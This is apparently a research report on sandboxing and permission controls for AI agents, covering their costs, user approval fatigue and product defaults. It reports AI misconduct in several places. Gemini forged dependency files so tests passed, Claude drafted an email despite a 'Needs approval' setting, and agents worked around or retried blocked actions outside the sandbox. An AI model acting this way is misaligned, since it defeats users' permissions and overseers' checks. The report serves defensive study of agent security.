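The Foundation tier is the minimum for every organisation with agents. Its main requirements, according to ForkLog, are a unique cryptographic identity for each running agent, short-lived tokens, denial by default and role-based access. Sprinto, a compliance software company, describes Enterprise as the target for most organisations of a meaningful size, with stronger identity controls, automated detection and formal governance. Advanced is for regulated settings where a breach would be most damaging.

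Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* quotes the guide's prediction that today's Advanced tier will become the Enterprise standard, and today's Enterprise tier will become Foundation. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* goes further than Foundation's short-lived tokens and recommends keeping credentials away from the agent altogether.

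Noyan's results suggest that the role-based access in the Foundation tier leaves a lot exposed. An agent in a finance department could satisfy a role-based rule and still have access to every invoice, payment and salary, even if its task is only to tidy one folder.

The guide also promotes "least agency", which Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* defines as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* describes this as a logical extension of the controls companies already place on system administrators. According to ForkLog, least agency covers how often an agent may act as well as what it may do. An invoice agent might have permission to move 200 files but not 20,000. The limit would have to count file changes rather than commands, because the script that deleted 48,000 files in September was a single command.

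## What does isolation cost developers?

Developers who use agents mostly lose time to isolation, because they have to set up the sandbox, deal with the tasks it breaks and maintain its exceptions. Developers who build agents have to make the sandbox work on several operating systems, handle its failures and satisfy customers whose security software can't inspect it. Researchers have measured how much isolation slows programs down and how often restrictions make agents fail. The evidence on set-up, upkeep and lost monitoring comes mostly from developers and companies describing their own work.

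### Setting up

A new sandbox lacks most of the tools, settings and logins that a developer's computer has accumulated. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) asked 33 current and former users of agent sandboxes what problems they had had. Eight mentioned setting everything up from scratch, eight mentioned networking, and seven said that sharing files with the sandbox was hard or slow. Only four complained about speed. Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties, but six of the seven who had stopped using a sandbox said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

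The survey was informal, and a third of the agent users who answered it worked in security, so most people would probably find set-up harder than the respondents did.

Prasakis also compared five sandboxes for Macs on 23 practical tests, such as whether installed software survives a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, which Prasakis built, each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Only SideKernel let the agent use the Claude login already on the Mac. Three of the five make developers choose which network ports to open before the sandbox starts, which is awkward if they don't yet know what the agent will run. Prasakis couldn't get a sixth product to work on either of two Macs. The tests don't cover setup time, which nobody seems to have measured.

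Set-up time also depends on the project. The software consultancy Scott Logic wrote in July 2026 that adapting an existing development environment to containers can be simple, a lot of work or not feasible. Process sandboxes such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap avoid most of this work because the agent keeps using the tools already on the computer. Scott Logic considers these sandboxes' isolation weaker and their Windows support immature.

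Some projects' tests start their own containers, which is a problem if the agent is already running in one. Alderson describes a common workaround: giving the agent access to the socket that controls Docker on the host computer. The tests then run, but the agent can also start a new container with access to the host's whole disk. A disposable virtual machine avoids this because it can have its own copy of Docker, and Alderson reports that one restored from a snapshot starts in seconds.

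### When an agent hits a limit

Restricted agents fail more often. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents the same 89 command-line tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, the agents had administrator rights, an open internet connection and a writable disk. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third also made most of the disk read-only, limited the network to about 205 domains that developers commonly use, and restricted privileges further. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them when something failed.

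Every agent did worse and cost more to run under the strictest rules. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21%.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest rules because they required something the rules prohibited. The results for the other 82 were:

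| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three quarters of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. An agent on a personal computer often runs under an ordinary account without those rights, so limiting its file and network access might lower its success rate by closer to the remaining 1.8 points. That difference is small to rely on because each agent attempted each task only three times under each set of rules.

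The agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 200 times on two tasks under the strictest rules and found that the typical cost roughly tripled. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't install it the usual way. Across the whole study, successful runs took 13% longer under the strictest rules and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for.

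Blocked network connections were the most common obstacle. They occurred in 500 of 2,051 runs, compared with 283 for missing privileges and 158 for protected files.

Developers can partly predict how much isolation will lower an agent's success rate. For 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest rules, and agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For another 32, that solution no longer worked although the task was still possible, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A developer could therefore run a project's normal build and tests inside the sandbox before giving the project to an agent. If they pass, isolation will probably have little effect on the agent's success.

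A missing component can also lead developers to accept a broken program if they check only the test results from the agent's sandbox. In tests without internet access, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that agents sometimes forged a component they couldn't download. Gemini did this in three tasks by inventing entries in the files that verify downloaded components, or by editing the stored copies. The programs passed their tests in the sandbox but failed in a clean container, which lacked the forged files.

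### Keeping up the exceptions

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A developer might have to allow a new website for one task and a new folder for the next. Scott Logic points out that agents also need access to outside services, such as source control and issue trackers, to be most useful. After enough exceptions, an agent may regain most of the developer's access.

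*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) records this upkeep in unusual detail. Roy uses Claude Code on a fluid-flow simulator, and some of the simulator's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads leaves the machine.

Roy wrote permission rules to protect one folder and one file. The list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, because every command that can read a file needs a separate rule for each location. The last revision added 30 rules to protect the file from 15 commands that Roy had already blocked for the folder.

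Over seven weeks, the harness refused 64 of the agent's commands:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Going outside the area where the agent could work | 28 |
| Using a destructive command, such as one that deletes files | 26 |
| Deliberately testing a boundary | 5 |
| Trying to reach a protected file | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

In 54 cases, the harness blocked a whole line of chained commands because only one of them broke a rule. For example, the agent would try to delete an old build folder, configure a new build and compile the program, and the rule against deletion stopped all three steps. An operating-system sandbox checks each operation as it happens, so it wouldn't reject a whole line in advance.

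None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. Roy warns that the counts can't be used to estimate a rate, and they leave out refusals by the agent's built-in file tools. Still, the counts suggest that broad rules about deletion and location cause much of the friction, and that the rules guarding secrets cause less.

Roy also considered moving the protected files to a separate account that would build the program for the agent. If that account reported only whether the build had worked, the agent couldn't use the compiler's error messages to correct its mistakes. If it passed the messages on, they might quote the protected files. A person would also have to maintain the build instructions, a job the agent could otherwise do.

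Company administrators have similar work. According to Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, an administrator's list of approved sites replaces the default list. To add one site, an administrator has to copy in all the defaults as well, and presumably keep that copy up to date. In the same forum discussion, a user complained that the sandbox had cut off the connection to a remote server.

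### Slower starts and slower files

Measured delays range from a few milliseconds to many seconds, depending on the technology and whether the software is already on the machine.

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed containers, gVisor, and two systems based on small virtual machines (Kata Containers and Firecracker). In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compared Docker with a process sandbox for Linux. Both papers promote their authors' own systems, so their comparisons with rival products deserve some caution. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports the effect of gVisor on agents in healthcare. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long a sandbox takes to start when it must first download its software.

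| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with the software already stored | Docker 0.57 s, gVisor 0.68 s, Kata 1.9 s, Firecracker 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Starting a container with nothing stored | 17.4 s, including 15.0 s to download and unpack packages | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Running one very short command | Process sandbox adds 5 ms; Docker takes about 44 times as long as the process sandbox | Wang and Zheng |
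| Requests handled by a database | Process sandbox shows no measurable loss; Docker handles 24% fewer | Wang and Zheng |
| Reading files in sequence | gVisor is 20–40% slower | *Caging the Agents* |

Isolation hardly slows pure calculation. In a test that searched for prime numbers, Docker, gVisor and Kata performed within half a percent of one another. Programs slow down when they make frequent requests to the operating system, for instance to open files or network connections. A small web server took more than ten times as long with gVisor as with Docker.

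For most agents, these delays are small compared with the wait for the model. *Caging the Agents* puts that wait at 0.5 to 3 seconds per response, while gVisor adds only 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. A two-second start doesn't matter much if the agent works in the same sandbox for an hour, but startup time matters more if the harness starts a new container for every command. By Wang and Zheng's figures, Docker would add about a quarter of a second each time, or roughly 25 seconds for 100 commands.

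Downloading packages takes much longer, and developers can't always do it in advance. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 31% of them the agent needed new packages after its first step. If the sandbox has no internet access, the agent can't get a package that wasn't included beforehand.

Better engineering can recover much of this time. Sivaraman and colleagues prepared 33 snapshots of running sandboxes, each with a different set of common packages already loaded. Across 1,535 requests, total start-up time was 20 minutes with the snapshots and 7.3 hours when packages were installed each time. In tests with an agent on data-analysis tasks, their system cut the total time from 4.4 hours to 3.35 hours.

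*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports a much higher overhead, with container and agent start-up taking 31–48% of total task time. Given the start-up times above, isolation itself probably accounts for little of this, and most of the time may be spent preparing the software. Memory is rarely an obstacle for containers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB per idle container and 200 MB at peak.

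### Supporting several operating systems

Linux, macOS and Windows have different isolation tools, so a company that builds an agent for all three has to build and test several sandboxes. The code editor Zed uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL, and has no sandbox for Windows command lines outside WSL. *Harness Engineering* (2026) lists even more variants for Google's Gemini CLI, with four options on Linux, Seatbelt on Macs and restricted permissions on Windows. Cursor took three months to introduce sandboxing on all three systems, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

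Builders also have to keep the sandbox working as operating systems and other tools change. In May 2026, threads on Cursor's user forum described a sandbox that couldn't look up website addresses, one that failed to start with a standard command shell on macOS 26, and searches that hung. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists similar complaints about other agents. In one, Codex's Windows sandbox produced an "access denied" error for every command, so users had to turn the sandbox off or give the agent full access, losing the protection of isolation in order to get back to work. These reports don't show how often such failures happen.

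### Cowork's virtual machine

Developers may give up some isolation to make a product more reliable, as Anthropic did with Claude Cowork. The agent's control loop originally ran inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside the machine so that Claude can still answer after such a failure and help the user find the fault.

Anthropic had other reasons for moving locally installed MCP tools out of the virtual machine. The tools were harder to audit there and sometimes broke when the machine's software changed. Some couldn't work there at all because they needed programs on the real computer, such as a database. The move left company administrators to decide which tools to trust.

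The virtual machine also hid Claude's activity from customers' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor for signs of an attack, such as a program reading files it doesn't normally use. This software could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running, but it couldn't inspect what happened inside, so it would miss a suspicious command that Claude ran there.

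Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve a log of events afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A log can help a company establish which files an agent sent out, but only after they have been sent. Zero trust calls for both tight limits and continuous monitoring, and here the limits made monitoring harder. Anthropic advises other builders to plan for this problem early. It gives no figures for how often the virtual machine failed or how many customers objected to the loss of monitoring.

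Other sandboxes have the same weakness. Of the five that Prasakis tested, only Docker Sandboxes gave users a log of the websites the sandbox had contacted.

### Do fewer interruptions repay the effort?

A sandbox can also save time. If the agent can't reach anything important, the harness can let it run most commands without asking for permission. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal, Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies measured their own products, and neither figure measures how much time people saved.

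As an illustration, suppose a developer gets 100 permission requests a day and spends 15 seconds on each, or 25 minutes in total. An 84% reduction leaves 16 requests, which take 4 minutes, so the sandbox saves 21 minutes a day. The time it takes to repay the set-up depends heavily on upkeep:

| Set-up time | Repaid with no upkeep | Repaid with 10 minutes of upkeep a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 working days | 6 working days |
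| 4 hours | 12 working days | 22 working days |
| 16 hours | 46 working days | 88 working days |

All of these numbers except the 84% are invented. With 20 requests a day, the sandbox would save only about 4 minutes, so with 10 minutes of daily upkeep the developer would never recover the time spent setting it up. The same is true for a developer who gets 100 requests but approves each in three seconds. However, an interruption can waste more time than the developer spends answering it, because the agent sits idle until the developer notices the request.

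Slower work could cancel some of the 21 minutes saved. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, successful runs took 13% longer under the strictest rules. At that rate, an agent that works for two hours a day would need almost 16 extra minutes. This would hardly affect a developer who does other work in the meantime, but one who waits for the result would lose most of the time saved.

The 84% figure also dates from October 2025, when Claude Code asked for approval before most actions. Developers who now use auto mode already get fewer approval requests, so a sandbox will probably save them less time.

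The calculation leaves out the damage that isolation prevents. If a sandbox prevented one accident that would have taken 40 hours to repair, it would save as much time as the example's reduction in requests saves in about 114 days.

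## Can users judge what an agent should be allowed to do?

A permission request protects users only if they can tell safe actions from dangerous ones and make the effort to do so. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them.

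The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

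That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that spends half an hour rewriting a program, but it is too slow to stop a single harmful command. Anthropic concedes that the approach depends on users being technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and that noticing gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person approves harmless requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, which is a higher rate than that of Claude Code users. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests. Those 30 could include all ten dangerous ones, or they could be picked at random, in which case the reviewer most likely caught none of the dangerous ones.

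Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think about what they are approving when they are able to judge it. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that runs tests.

To settle the question, researchers need requests that they already know are dangerous or harmless. They could then count how many dangerous requests users approve and how many harmless ones users refuse, preferably while the users work on their own projects.

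In Anthropic's August study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

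That is hard to attribute to sensible trust. But the testers' own files weren't at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support making automatic approval the default. The drop over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also occur because the people who reach 50 requests are the ones who click quickly. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

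Human review also added little to the automatic check. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed, the testers refused only six.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions.

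### What developers say they do

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approve seven kinds of agent action this way. 64% often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

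A reviewer can come back to code on the screen, but a user answering a permission request, often in the middle of other work, has to predict effects that may never show up in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to often approve some actions without close review. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps these developers watch the agent while it works and feel less need to vet each request. The researchers also note that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk.

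That defence is weaker for the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they approved without close review more often than the other respondents did. All of this is self-reported, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast.

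Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of a tool meant to save time. But three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

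Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a user's repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may only have been tired or facing a deadline. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions. If a tired user has approved 50 deletions without checking them, such a system could approve the next one on its own.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that one command or to anything that requires the password. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals.

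### The Android precedent

Phones had a similar problem more than a decade ago. Android used to list an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people paid attention to these lists and understood them, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25.

Few users paid attention to app permissions. Slides by Egelman (2012), one of the study's authors, report that 17.5% of survey respondents claimed to look at permissions, and 17% of laboratory participants actually looked while installing an app. Another 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Comprehension was worse, with only 3% of survey respondents correctly answering all three questions about what permissions meant. The laboratory sample was tiny (17% is about four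 people), but the survey produced almost the same figure for attention.

Android has since changed its most sensitive permission requests to appear when an app needs them. An app now tends to request the camera when someone tries to take a photo, and the user can refuse and keep the app. Coding agents also ask when they are about to act, which avoids the old problem of showing people a list of permissions before they have any reason to care.

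An agent can ask users dozens of times in a session to approve commands that a model has only just written, whereas a phone app asks for a few permissions that its developer chose in advance, such as access to the camera or contacts.

### Rules that users write in advance

People would have fewer permission requests to answer if they could decide whole categories of them in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach in August 2026 on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software.

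Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions and described each in plain language. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, served the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In these, the assistant tried to call the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

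One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model had already approved eight of the required actions, and users decided on the other ten requests, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For this group, five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

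| | Decided on every action | Model approved some actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The 14.5-point gap with the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups, and the rules didn't reliably save time.

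The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the assistant acted, and then they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under a permissive rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no required action, but participants could not have known that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

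It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more overreach. The 67% excludes actions blocked by a "never" rule, so it describes a more permissive selection of people and actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because with those actions included, about 60% of overreach still went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

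Overreach in this study isn't always harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved the call to the airport, and someone who accepts $12 insurance may want it. The more worrying result is that participants approved 24 of 56 requests for things they had earlier said an assistant should never do.

The study was a single scripted session of about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Each person had at most 18 requests, too few to show much about fatigue. The four categories were broad, and more specific rules might have worked better. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar in the original sample.

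Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions an "ask" rule will send back to them for approval, and offering narrower rules once a pattern emerges. For instance, after the user approves several messages to one person, the assistant could propose a rule allowing messages to that person only. Salerno and colleagues' warning about approval fatigue applies here, but the user has to confirm the new rule.

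### What current agents let users decide

A user's decision also has to take effect. Of the 21 research systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, twelve try to reduce the user's effort. Six of these accept rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules without asking, and one learns from a sample of past choices. Twelve of the 21 enforce permissions through predictable software or by asking the user, and eleven define their rules formally. No system combines reduced effort, this kind of enforcement and formal rules. Only six clearly allow users to change or withdraw a permission later.

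The five commercial products in the review were better at letting people change their minds, but in May and June 2026 they still had odd gaps:

- In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking and, when questioned, answered that the prompt had implied permission. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.
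- A new session in Claude Cowork started without the old session's folder permissions, but the old session still had them if the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to revoke them within the app.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. It opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT required.
- Codex let users switch its automatic reviewer on or off, but only for every tool at once.

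The user in the first case had clearly chosen to be asked, but the product didn't ask, so better judgement by the user would not have changed the outcome. An unwanted email draft does no damage, and the companies may have fixed some of these gaps since.

### One command, two users

Anthropic gives an example of a command that an agent might want to run:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command searches the current folder, and every folder inside it, for files whose names end in ".tmp", and deletes them without moving them to the recycle bin. A programmer can work this out in a few seconds, and would know to check which folder is current and whether any program still needs the files. An office worker sees mostly punctuation, and has to guess or trust the agent because it hasn't caused trouble so far.

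Anthropic concludes that an agent needs stricter isolation when its users are less able to oversee it, which is why the company launched Claude Code with approval requests and Cowork with a virtual machine. Anthropic argues that if approving an exception takes expertise most users lack, the boundary should be absolute and always on.

This is convincing for office workers. Anthropic cites no test of how office workers handle shell commands, but they probably wouldn't do well.

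The argument is weaker as a reason to give programmers less isolation. A programmer who approves a command without reading it is no safer than someone who can't read it, and the testing and survey evidence suggests that this happens often. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code and added a sandbox. Programmers also often have more to lose, since their computers may hold credentials for live systems. Expertise is a poor reason to do without a sandbox, though it does make programmers better at configuring one and deciding on the occasional exception.

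Office workers can judge more than the example suggests if the request describes consequences. The owner of the invoices can answer "Permanently delete 212 files from Invoices?" better than a programmer can. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, blocked about 60% of overreach when they decided on every plain-language request. That rate isn't comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, because Yan's participants had little to do except answer requests, while the testers were busy coding.

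The plain-language description has to be accurate. A model that has followed an attacker's instructions might describe a theft as a backup, so where possible, ordinary software should work out which files a command will affect. Sorting actions into simple categories is also error-prone. In a simulation, a model-based system that Yan built for this failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

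People seem more certain about limits than about commands. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 81% were more willing to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded. Yan's participants were reluctant to commit to such limits, but they had to make rules for whole categories of future actions, and "never spend money" would also have ruled out the taxi. Choosing a folder is easier, because someone who gives Cowork only the invoices folder keeps the agent's code away from the tax returns without writing a rule about them or reading any commands.

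## Who is expected to isolate agents today?

OpenAI and Cursor sandbox their coding agents' commands by default, while Anthropic and Google leave it to users to turn a sandbox on. Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for what its agents do. Official guidance divides the work of isolating agents between the companies that make them and the organisations that run them. New European law will require software makers to ship secure defaults from December 2027.

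### Defaults in five products

The table compares four coding agents with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. Most of the details come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Product | Isolation by default | What it covers | How users remove or widen it | Warning or notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Shell commands and the programs they start | Once on, through the `/sandbox` panel or a settings file | A warning if the sandbox can't start, after which commands run without it |
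| Codex | On | Commands, which can write only to the workspace and temporary folders and have no network access | Full-access mode or `--yolo` | Documentation marks this "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended" |
| Gemini CLI | Off, except in `--yolo` mode | Shell commands and file changes | Nothing to remove unless the user has turned it on | A request for approval when a sandboxed command needs more access |
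| Cursor | On for shell commands that can work inside it | Shell commands | "Run Everything" mode | A notice when a command runs outside the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | On | Shell commands and code that Claude writes | Connecting more folders or allowing more websites | Advice against using its browser tools for sensitive information |

The `--yolo` option has opposite effects on the sandbox in two of these products. In Gemini CLI, it approves every tool call automatically and turns the sandbox on. In Codex, it removes both the approvals and the sandbox. A developer who switches between them could easily be mistaken about whether the sandbox is on.

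Codex recommends letting the agent edit files in a folder that is under version control, and read-only access for any other folder. An invoices folder probably has no version control, so a user who accepted the recommendation would have to approve any renaming.

Cursor's default settings are looser. The agent can read files outside the workspace without asking, although users have been able to change this since October 2026. Sandboxed commands can also connect to a built-in list of sites that developers commonly use. The list includes GitHub and several cloud storage services where anyone can open an account, so an attacker might be able to receive stolen files there, much as in the attack on Cowork.

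On a Mac, the default profile of Gemini CLI's Seatbelt sandbox restricts where the agent can write but allows network access and most file reads, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. Turning on the sandbox would therefore not stop the invoice agent from reading a tax return and sending it to a website.

Many individuals can no longer use Gemini CLI. Google was due to stop serving free users and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026 (TechRadar, *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0*). Organisations with the right licences and people with paid API keys keep access (Virtualization Review, *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, 2026).

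The replacement, Antigravity CLI, also leaves its sandbox off. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows a settings screen with "Sandbox Mode" off and the agent set to ask before it runs commands. The strictest setting, which the guide describes as "zero-trust", only makes the agent ask the user before it uses any tool that does more than read. This setting depends on the user's answers, so it is closer to constant supervision than to zero trust as NIST defines it.

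Cowork's users don't have to set up a sandbox. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the sandbox has run on Anthropic's servers by default, although existing desktop deployments can keep running it locally. The agent can still read and write files in the folders that users connect.

Cowork can also act outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises particular caution with computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, because this bypasses the permission checks on Cowork's other tools.

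### Is Codex the only coding agent with a sandbox on by default?

*Sandboxing and execution isolation* (July 2026), by the consultancy Stride, states that most coding agents leave sandboxing for the user to turn on and that only Codex enables it by default.

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI leave isolation to the user, but Codex, Cursor and Zed do not. Cursor's *Terminal* already described a default sandbox in May 2026, and Zed sandboxes its agent's command line and web-fetching tool by default.

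Cursor's sandbox is on by default, but some commands can run outside it. When a command needs wider access, such as to write outside the workspace, a classifier can let it run without the sandbox. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor revised its documentation in June to call the classifier and the lists of approved commands best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. On Windows, the sandbox requires WSL2.

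### When a sandbox is on but doesn't apply

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox through the `/sandbox` panel enables it only for the current project. Commands in other projects run outside the sandbox unless the user has also turned it on in their general settings.

The sandbox may also fail to start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy blocks bubblewrap until the user adds an exception. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes the program exit instead.

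Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user sees a request labelled "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the classifier allows or blocks the retry. But if the user has already approved a type of command, such as anything that starts with "curl" (a common tool for sending and fetching data), that approval also covers the retry, which then runs without a prompt. Users can prevent such retries with "strict sandbox mode".

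An employer can make these choices for its staff. Claude Code lets administrators require the sandbox and then ignores project settings that would loosen it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows how administrators can restrict Codex to its read-only and workspace modes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises organisations to decide whether sandboxing is compulsory and who is accountable for an agent's actions.

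### What Windows and macOS provide

macOS and Windows supply tools for sandboxing a coding agent, but neither applies them automatically. The agent's maker or the user has to do it.

Isolating an agent is fairly easy for Mac users because Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Zed can all use macOS's built-in Seatbelt sandbox. However, Apple's manual marks `sandbox-exec`, the command that starts a program under Seatbelt, as deprecated, so developers shouldn't count on Apple keeping it.

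On a Mac, permission to open the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders generally goes to the terminal app, not to each program that runs inside it. If a user once let the terminal open Documents, an agent started there can open it too.

Support on Windows varies more:

| Product | Sandbox on Windows without WSL2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | None |
| Codex | Yes, built by OpenAI |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, but off by default |
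| Cursor | None |
| Zed | None |

Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox uses integrity levels, labels that stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. The labels stay on the files after the session ends, and users have to reset them by hand if they cause problems.

Windows also has its own virtual machine software, Hyper-V, which Anthropic uses to isolate Cowork when Cowork runs locally. Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of the desktop, is available in the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions but not in Home, the edition on many personal computers.

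In November 2025, Microsoft began testing a Windows 11 feature that gives an agent its own account and a separate desktop. This lets Windows distinguish the agent from its user and give the agent fewer permissions. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

### What the terms of service say

Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for everything they submit and for "all Actions", the things Claude does for them. Users also promise that directing Claude to take an action won't break the law. According to the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, the same document includes a warning that actions may contain errors or not work as the user intended.

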